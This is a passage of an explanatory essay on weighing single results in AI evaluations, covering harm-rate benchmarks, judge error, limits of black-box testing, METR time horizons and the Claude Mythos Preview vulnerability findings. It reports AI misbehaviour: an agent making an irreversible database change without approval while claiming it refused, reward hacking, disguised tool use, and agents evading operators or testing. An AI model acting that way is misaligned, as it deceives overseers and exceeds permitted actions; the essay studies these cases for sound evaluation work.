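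The harmful answer is still the stronger evidence at this rate. Kaur calculates that the two results carry equal weight when p is about 0.13 percent, or (ln 2)/520, and calls this the crossing rate. Above it, the clean result is the stronger evidence, which Kaur presents as an answer to critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

The claim needs careful reading. Kaur's own table lists the size of each ratio in bits, where one bit is a doubling or a halving, and leaves out its direction. At a rate of 1 percent, the clean result scores 3.8 bits and the harmful answer 2.8, which looks like a clean sheet beating a counterexample. In fact both results favour the safer hypothesis. The riskier hypothesis predicts about five harmful answers in 520 and the safer one between two and three, so a model that gives only one has done better than either predicts. Kaur notes the change of direction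 in the text, but it is easy to miss. The ratios themselves, including a row for 0.2 percent worked out from Kaur's formulas, make it plain:

| Rate on the riskier hypothesis | Harmful answers expected, riskier and safer | Clean result multiplies the odds by | One harmful answer multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 and 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 and 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% | 1.04 and 0.52 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
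| 0.1% | 0.52 and 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 and 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

One harmful answer is neutral evidence when p is about 0.27 percent, twice the crossing rate, and counts in the model's favour when p is higher. So p must be between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent for a counterexample to count against the model and still be outweighed by the clean result. That is a narrow range to base a general lesson on.

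Kaur's broader idea is the *evidential ceiling*, the largest factor by which one result can move the odds under a fixed testing budget. For a benchmark used to argue that a model is safe, the ceiling is the likelihood ratio of a clean result. At a rate of 1 percent, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds of the riskier hypothesis, and 458 are enough to cut them to a tenth. At 0.01 percent, the same reductions require 13,862 and 46,049 prompts. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur suggests that developers worried about harms that rare should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence, or for red teaming that discriminates better between the hypotheses.

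These figures measure how often a model gives harmful answers, which depends on its willingness as well as its ability. A model could be able to explain how to make chlorine gas and still refuse all 520 requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that even prompts that mostly draw refusals can sometimes yield useful instructions when researchers sample many answers. Kaur therefore treats a harm rate as the combined result of the model, the prompting, the scoring rule and the sampling. The same arithmetic applies to any pass-or-fail test, so an evaluator could replace "harmful answer" with "working exploit" throughout.

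### The claim that no prompt will ever work

Neither of Kaur's hypotheses is a claim that the model cannot do something. If the claim is that the model cannot produce the output under any elicitation, one harmful answer is again nearly enough to refute it, despite the 520 safe ones.

Suppose a capable model would give the harmful output on one benchmark prompt in 100,000. It has a 99.5 percent chance of getting through 520 prompts without doing so, while an incapable model is certain to get through. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.995, which barely changes them. Kaur gives a reproduced success a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports a success when there is none. If ε is 1 percent, the success multiplies the odds by 100.

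Kaur's 1/ε is an upper limit, since it assumes that a capable model would be sure to produce the finding. The model in this example gives a real success in only about half a percent of 520-prompt runs. If false alarms occur in 1 percent of runs, a capable model sets off an alarm in about 1.5 percent of runs and an incapable one in 1 percent, so an unchecked alarm multiplies the odds that the model is capable by only 1.5. If the testers also rerun the prompt and ask an expert to read the answer, and these checks let through a false alarm in only one run in 100,000 without rejecting real successes, a finding that passes them multiplies the odds by about 520.

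Automated scoring is often too unreliable to do this checking alone. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under GCG, an attack that adds computer-generated text to a request. Human raters counted 48 responses as successful attacks. A word-matching rule found 41 of these but also flagged 27 responses that the raters did not count, so 40 percent of its flags were false. OpenAI's moderation tool found only 13 of the 48 and falsely flagged 45 others. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 but falsely flagged only 6 others. Based on these counts, a flag from the HarmBench classifier multiplies the odds that a response is harmful by about 93, and a flag from the moderation tool multiplies them by about 6.

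The measured success rate also depends on the cut-off. On one judge's scale of 1 to 5, the attack succeeded 4.6 percent of the time if a score of 3 or more counted as success, and 1.3 percent if only a 5 counted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language models used as judges do on average only slightly better than a coin flip on adversarial attacks. An attack can score well by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of the target model's. A judge no better than a coin flip would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so its verdict could not refute any claim.

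Scoring can also hide a success. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave AI agents tasks in a simulated company database and compared the database before and after each run. One task required the agent to wait for approval before making an irreversible change. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change without waiting but wrote that it had refused, so anyone who scored only the transcripts would have counted those runs as safe refusals.

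### Claims that a rate is below a threshold

A developer who cannot show that a capability is absent can still try to show that it is rare. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set this up as a one-sided test. The tester picks a threshold p₀ and starts by assuming that the true success rate is at least p₀. If the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be very unlikely at a rate of p₀, the tester concludes that the true rate is lower.

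A run with no successes supports the claim at the usual 5 percent level if (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, where p₀ is the threshold success rate and n is the number of attempts. With a threshold of 1 percent, this takes 299 attempts, or 473 if the tester allows one success. One success therefore doesn't refute the claim, but supporting it takes 174 more attempts. The tester must fix the rule in advance, because someone who keeps adding attempts until the test passes will eventually pass models that should fail.

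By the same arithmetic, if all 520 attempts fail, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 0.57 percent. If one attempt succeeds, the upper bound rises to 0.91 percent, and the tester also gains a lower bound of about 0.01 percent at the same confidence.

Testing can stop early if the rule allows it. In a sequential probability ratio test, the tester multiplies the likelihood ratios after every attempt and stops as soon as the product passes an upper or lower limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's version needs up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the capability is truly absent. They also correct for testing many capabilities at once, since with enough tests a few unsafe models will pass by luck. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. For twenty capabilities and a threshold of 1 percent, this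 raises the number of clean attempts each one needs from 299 to 597.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them. Kaur's figures for public benchmarks suggest the same problem. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1 percent has a 59 percent chance of giving no harmful answers on 520 prompts, and a 12 percent chance on 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest suite Kaur reviewed. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts. The 5 percent limit is only a convention, and a better one would depend on the consequences of wrong decisions.

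An unreliable judge shifts the threshold itself. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive the correction. If the judge flags a share TPR of the real failures and a share FPR of the acceptable answers, then a true failure rate of α appears as

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

Say the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3 percent of safe ones. It would then flag about 3.9 percent of answers from a model exactly at a 1 percent threshold for harmful answers, and 3 percent from a perfectly safe model. To tell these apart, the tester has to know the judge's error rates quite precisely. Feng and colleagues estimate those rates from a small set of answers that humans have labelled, then make the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty. In their simulations, every practical method they tried did worse than an ideal one that knew the judge's error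 rates exactly.

### What finitely many tests can certify

The claims so far have been about averages over some population of prompts. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that random sampling can certify such claims without assuming anything about how the model works. The number of tests needed depends on the precision required, not on the model's size or design. Certifying the average separately in fifty unrelated settings takes roughly fifty times as many tests. If the settings overlap, far fewer are enough because one test can count towards several averages.

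Claims about every case are different. "The model adds correctly" might mean that it gets every sum right, and Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing, in which evaluators see only inputs and outputs, can fail to check such a claim even with an enormous number of tests. Their proof compares a model that is always right with one that is wrong only on a single block of inputs at an unknown place. With inputs of 40 binary digits, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities. If the faulty block contains 1,001 of them, an evaluator who asks 270 million questions, choosing each based on the answers so far, will still miss the block about three times in four. When that happens, the two models will have given identical answers. Knowing that the model is a fairly small program does not help, because a small program can produce such a block.

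The theorem also covers claims that a model cannot do something. If we count any input that gets the model to do X as a fault, then the claim that the model never does X is the claim that there are no faults. A search can miss a small block of prompts that work, just as it can miss a block of wrong sums.

Wu and colleagues also describe an exception. A parity function picks out certain digits of its input and reports whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, a wrong one has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty random tests. The evaluator can draw a conclusion about every input from so few tests because any error must be widespread. Nobody has shown that the errors of language models, or the prompts that bring out dangerous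 output, are similarly widespread, and past attacks that rely on an odd string of characters suggest the opposite.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a related result for models whose harmful behaviour depends on a hidden context. If that context appears in one test input out of a million, black-box testing establishes little until testers have run well over a million tests. According to the paper, testers who can probe the model's internal workings can get round this limit.

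### Ten attempts that count as one

Ten failures cancelled one success in the earlier example only because they were independent. Test prompts often aren't independent, because benchmark writers tend to write many variations on a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. ρ is 0 if those answers are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Kaur's example has 25 prompts per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, which would reduce the 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153.

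Repeated attempts at one task can be far more alike than that. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a coding benchmark. At 0.8, ten attempts at the same task give about as much evidence as 1.2 attempts at different tasks. The ten failures would then divide the odds by about 1.5 instead of 32, far too little to cancel a success with a ratio of 30. Kaur warns that putting such an adjusted number into the formulas is only a rough approximation, but the correlation clearly makes the ten failures weaker evidence.

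Repeated verdicts from one judge also add little independent evidence. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one answer were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. A tester who doubts a verdict of "harmful" would therefore learn more by running the code or asking a chemist than by asking the same judge again.

For a claim about a single task, repeated attempts are still good evidence, and they may be the only way to catch an occasional failure. Khurdi tested nine models in 2,128 database runs and found no task on which a model did damage every time. In the main group of thirteen model-task pairs that ever produced damage, a single run did no damage 80 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 runs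 to reduce the chance of missing the damage to below 5 percent. The correlations were lower here than on the coding benchmark, 0.21 across one large group of results, so repeated runs added more information. However, Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage some of the time, and the results don't show how common such tasks are in real work.

Attempts can be hard to count. If a red-teamer sends a hundred messages, adjusting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. Kaur also cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so we can use the figure to estimate how many prompts cause trouble, but not how many responses were harmful, though responses are what users receive.

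### From test prompts to real users

A clean result on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on harm from another set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with about 9,000 questions from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. This counts less against the benchmarks than it may seem to, because they are meant to resemble attacks and most users aren't attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

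Developers can narrow the gap by testing on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take recent conversations with an older model, delete its last reply and have the new model write another. They forecast how often the new model would misbehave, and when they checked after release, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Models were also much less likely to recognize that they were being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and almost all traditional test items.

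Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report a much larger error in their worst forecast for GPT-5.4. They predicted that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast was too low mostly because the simulated tools didn't behave quite like the real ones. The method also cannot measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, which rules out many of the catastrophic cases. It measures what models tend to do for ordinary users, not what a determined attacker could get from them.

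Even if the test prompts were perfectly representative, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 prompts would almost certainly pass a 520-prompt benchmark, and would give about ten harmful answers in a million uses. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such rare failures from small tests by estimating the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt, even if the model never gives one in the test. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so they fit a curve to the ten highest and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

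Researchers tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 percent of the time. The forecasts treat a failed prompt that had a one percent chance of producing a harmful answer very differently from one that had a one-in-a-billion chance, although a benchmark would record both as safe. They also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which is not true when an attacker learns from each refusal.

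## One success by an agent that usually fails at long tasks

An AI agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor. It may finish nearly every ten-minute programming job and almost no week-long one, so its success rate at programming depends on the length of the job. If it does finish a week-long job, it may have become more capable, or this may be one of the occasional successes expected without any improvement.

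METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single one.

### How METR measures a time horizon

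METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how task lengths are measured. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies mostly on experts' estimates.

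The agent then attempts each task six separate times, for roughly a thousand runs in all, and a program scores the results. Software and staff look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Human reviewers decide whether to rescore suspicious runs.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom. The curve can be written as

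P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls. The odds of success are (h/t)ᵏ, so every doubling of the length cuts the odds by the same factor. The 50 percent horizon is h. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take METR's human testers about two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't equal two hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and its testers start with little or no background, like new hires.

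### The latest horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, 2026, describes tests of public models on longer and more open-ended tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably a 50 percent horizon, METR's headline measure, which is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time.

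Figures for the 80 percent horizon are harder to find for recent models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of about 5.5. In February 2026, METR first estimated the horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours at 50 percent and just over one hour at 80 percent, a ratio of about 14. METR then corrected a mistake in its fitting, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the revised 50 percent figure as about 12 hours. METR describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar, but their ratio can evidently vary a lot between models.

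These numbers are imprecise. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called that set nearly saturated, meaning the best models solved most of it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. She explained that the set had few very long tasks and that the times humans would need for them were often guesses.

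The human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could be anything from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. Allowing for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so METR's trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

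METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. So there is no measured horizon at the reliability people would want before leaving an agent alone with something important.

### What "it can do a task this long" means

Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and an 80 percent horizon of 30 minutes. Then k is 1, so the odds of success are h/t. The last two columns assume that attempts are independent.

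| Human working time | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | almost certain | 11% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 89% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 32 hours | 6% | 45% | practically never |

The claim that this agent can do an eight-hour task is true if it means that the agent will probably succeed at least once in ten tries, but false if it means that the agent can be relied on to succeed on a single try. If the task takes 32 hours, or four working days, even ten tries probably won't produce a success.

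The last column matters for jobs that have to go right every time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) cites τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks on which agents that sometimes finish a task look much less reliable when they have to succeed in every repeated trial. In the illustration, an agent that succeeds four times in five has an 11 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

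One success on a 32-hour task refutes the claim that the agent never completes tasks that long, but it is consistent with an estimated horizon of two hours, which implies about six successes in every hundred such tasks.

The success raises the odds of a longer horizon a little. Suppose the rival hypothesis is a four-hour horizon with the same steepness. The chance of success on the 32-hour task is then 11 percent instead of 6, so a success multiplies the odds of the longer horizon by about 1.9, while a failure multiplies them by 0.94. On a half-hour task, the chance of success is 89 percent under the longer horizon and 80 percent under the shorter one, so a success multiplies the odds by only 1.1 and a failure by 0.56. Giving more weight to successes than to failures is therefore justified for tasks far beyond the agent's horizon, but not for tasks well within it.

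A lone success on a long task also needs checking more than one on a short task. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. There is a real chance that an agent with only one recorded success at that length cheated.

Reading the record of the run can also show how the agent succeeded. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), language models compared pairs of transcripts from tasks that the tested models had solved. Researchers used these comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder tasks. Their error was about a fifth of that of a baseline that gave every new model the average score of older ones. But the method used many transcripts per model, and it underrated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked in a new way.

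### Trying the same task again

The table's figures for ten attempts are too optimistic for real agents. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of those tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3 percent of the time.

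Much therefore depends on whether an agent with a 20 percent success rate on eight-hour tasks sometimes solves every task or always solves the same few. If it has a 20 percent chance on each task, it will solve 89 percent of them when given ten attempts at each. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, it will still solve only 20 percent. Real agents fall between these two cases.

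If an agent has a 20 percent chance of success on every task, its one success was luck, and it will probably fail if it tries the same task again. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks, it will solve this one again but probably fail the next task of the same length. Rerunning the solved task a few times usually shows which description is closer to the truth. Even if the agent succeeds every time, it has shown reliability on only one task, and Harding and Sharadin ask for reliability across tasks of the same kind.

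GPT-5 may also have some chance of solving the tasks it always failed. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task will fail six times in a row 53 percent of the time. Six failures show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of success is below about 39 percent.

### OpenAI's research tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. OpenAI has published success rates for work that its own researchers handed to agents, most recently in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed these shares of tasks without human intervention:

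| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks were whatever researchers asked agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, explains how OpenAI scored such requests. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each request had turned out, and OpenAI grouped the requests by how long each would probably have taken a person. It excluded requests with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they had learned by October which jobs agents are good at, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not changed.

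"Without human intervention" is a strict condition. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. A task finished with such help shows that a researcher and an agent can do it together, but it doesn't refute the claim that the agent cannot do it alone.

The kind of task matters as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, and 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves finished models to users. At those rates, we should expect about one success in every four attempts at writing serving code and about one failure in every five attempts at monitoring.

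Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's data with the benchmark trend. Extending METR's results with scores from another index gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's real work, which would be about 12 minutes. A rough check gives a similar figure of about 16 minutes, using a logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures with the bands centred on about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The same curve crosses 50 percent at a little over two hours.

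The gap is real, but the factor of 133 exaggerates it. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, and the 12 minutes is far below the lengths in the table. Some requests may also have been impossible, or too vague for a stranger to meet. If a fifth of the requests were like that, no agent could reach 80 percent success at any length, so every agent's 80 percent horizon would be zero.

Still, other tests of open-ended work had similar results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If a model finishes a week-long programming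 task with a clear answer, that refutes the claim that models cannot do that sort of task, but it is little evidence against the claim that they cannot choose a good research question.

### When a low success rate is enough to do harm

An attacker who can easily try many times may not care that an agent usually fails. At a success rate of 6 percent, the first success takes about 17 independent attempts on average, and 50 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Someone who wants to break into a widely used program can make all 50 attempts against a private copy.

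A working exploit is usually easy to recognise because it gives the attacker control of the program, but checking whether any of 50 recipes for a toxin is right could take a laboratory and weeks of work.

Failures can also give the attacker away. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker caught. If the attacker carries on until one or the other happens, the chance of eventual success is

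p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 6 percent, an attacker that can keep trying with no risk of being caught will eventually succeed. If 1 percent of failures lead to discovery, the chance of eventual success is about 86 percent, and if 20 percent do, it is about 24 percent. If the first failure always gives the attacker away, it is 6 percent. So defenders can make an unreliable agent much less dangerous by noticing failed attempts, without changing the model.

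Unlike the attacker with a private copy, an agent that has to hide from its own operators for weeks gets only one attempt, and each visible mistake may end it. A single success under easier conditions is very weak evidence that the agent would succeed here. The last column of the illustrative table is a better guide to this case than the column for ten attempts.

Breaking a long task into parts can greatly raise an agent's chance of success. METR tries to use tasks that are hard to divide. It doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could do them side by side. But suppose an attacker divides the 32-hour task in the illustration into 16 two-hour pieces, each as hard as an ordinary two-hour task, and can check each piece before going on. With up to ten independent tries per piece, the agent finishes the whole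 job 98 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for ten tries at the undivided task. The agent's horizon is still two hours. The success also depended on the person who divided the work, so it is evidence of what the two can do together.

### Whether the cut-off is arbitrary

When an agent's success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer, any line between "can" and "can't" looks arbitrary. The agent doesn't change abruptly at a 50 percent success rate, and Zhu and Cai note that many deployments require a higher one. Someone who sets the line at 80 percent will say that the same agent can do only much shorter tasks.

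Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the deeper objection that AI capability has no good scale. On a good scale, each extra unit always means the same improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Task length is not such a scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The simple logistic curve does not capture this, so success rates read off it are approximate.

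Lewis's objection counts against statements such as "this model is twice as capable as the last one", but it is weaker against claims that a system cannot do something. The claim "the agent completes fewer than 10 percent of the eight-hour tasks in this suite" contains an arbitrary number, but it is definite enough that repeated tests could provide strong evidence against it.

The cut-off success rate also needn't be arbitrary if it depends on what the agent is for. If each attempt costs an attacker c and a success is worth V, trying is profitable on average when the probability of success, p, is greater than c/V, provided failures carry no other penalty. For an attacker who pays $1,000 per attempt at an exploit worth $100,000, a sensible cut-off is 1 percent. An employer who would lose a customer over each mistake needs a cut-off far above METR's 80 percent.

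The mix of tasks is still arbitrary. An evaluator could move OpenAI's agents above or below almost any cut-off by including more monitoring tasks or more tasks that involve serving code. Evaluators should therefore choose both the tasks and the cut-off before the test, as developers do when they set warning thresholds for their models. If they choose afterwards, they can count the same lone success as either a capability or a fluke.

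## Claude Mythos Preview and the small models shown the same bugs

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious old flaws in widely used software and written working attacks on some of them. The company limited access to selected partners through Project Glasswing so they could start repairing their software before similar models became common. The same day, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, published a test in which small, cheap models recognised two of the same flaws. Some of the press took this as a debunking, as The Decoder's title *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* suggests. Much of the dispute arises because the two companies had set their models different tasks.

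### What Anthropic gave the model

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could misuse. The model could read the code, run the program and use debugging tools to test suspected flaws. It ended each run by reporting either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with steps to reproduce it.

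To spread out the search, the model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then searched one file each, starting with the highest rated, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. People designed this process, but nobody knew where the flaws were, so nobody could tell the model where to find them.

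The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a stranger crash a machine over the network. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. In most of the runs the model was looking at other files, so its success rate on this flaw was not one in a thousand.

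In FreeBSD, a related system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw that could give a stranger on the internet full control of a server. The researchers had also asked for exploits, working attacks that use a flaw, to help them decide which reports were most urgent. The model went through hundreds of files over several hours and produced an exploit that worked, with no help after the first request.

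These successes are unusually easy to trust because a crash or a working exploit can be checked by running it, and the model can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. People helped with other parts of the work, for example by working with the model to make some of its browser exploits more severe. Outside professionals also checked reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

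The model had failures too. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it had no working remote exploit, although it wrote several exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also found a flaw in a program for running virtual machines but couldn't write an exploit for it.

Most of Claude Mythos Preview's findings are still unconfirmed. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the model reported 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. By May 22, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and judged 90.8 percent to be real. That rate may not hold for the other 21,119, because Anthropic prioritized the most severe reports for review. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly argues that the showcased examples may be unrepresentative if the unfiltered output is full of false alarms.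 One confirmed flaw that decades of expert review missed is still enough to refute the claim that no AI can find such flaws, but false alarms affect how far anyone can rely on the model.

### What AISLE gave the small models

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* started from the published flaws. For FreeBSD, Fort extracted the single function that contained the flaw and asked the models to assess it for vulnerabilities. He told them that the function handled login credentials arriving over the network and that one of its values came from the incoming message. Each model got one request and no tools.

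All eight models found the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. It is an open-weight model, which means anybody can download and run it.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. It involves wraparound, in which a number that grows too large starts again from the bottom of its range. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as "consider wraparound behavior". Even so, only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2 got most of it, and the other six fell short to varying degrees. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

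Fort calls these results an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous scan. That isn't quite right, because the models also lacked tools that might have helped them, but the hints clearly made the task easier.

Two days later he added a test a reader had suggested. He gave six models the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They flagged the flawed version all 18 times, but they also flagged the repaired version 12 of 18 times. On its own, a verdict of "vulnerable" from this group therefore multiplies the odds that the function is flawed by only 1.5. GPT-OSS-20b flagged both versions every time, so its verdict doesn't change the odds at all.

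The models' explanations are better evidence than their verdicts. On the flawed code they described the actual mistake and mostly got the arithmetic right, but on the repaired code they usually invented a different mistake. Only GPT-OSS-120b gave the right verdict in all six runs. The sample is still small, since a model that is right only 37 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of being right three times out of three.

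Both companies had a commercial interest in their claims. The Next Web reports that AISLE advertises a product as about ten times more cost-efficient than models such as Mythos. Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, claims that his company matches Mythos at finding flaws, though not at writing exploits. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for having a uniquely powerful model, and The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. These interests may well have affected which tests each company ran and what it put in the headline, though they can't change whether a piece of code is flawed. To his credit, Fort published the transcripts and the embarrassing results on the repaired code.

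### Five tasks in one phrase

"Can find vulnerabilities" runs together at least five tasks, and the two sets of results overlap on only some of them.

| Task | Anthropic's demonstrations | Fort's first test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | The model ranked the files itself | Not tested, because Fort chose the function |
| Recognising a flaw in a given passage | Yes, for both flaws | FreeBSD, 8 of 8 models; OpenBSD, 1 of 8 in full |
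| Rejecting sound code | Reviewers upheld 90.8 percent of the reports they checked | 1 of 6 models was right every time |
| Building a working exploit | Yes for FreeBSD, no for a remote attack on Linux | Not tested, because the models only described possible attacks |
| Taking over a network | Not tested | Not tested |

Fort's result refutes the claim that no small model can recognise the FreeBSD flaw when shown the function that contains it. He said explicitly that it does not show small models discovering and exploiting the flaw on their own, though some of the coverage was less careful about this.

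### The needle without the haystack
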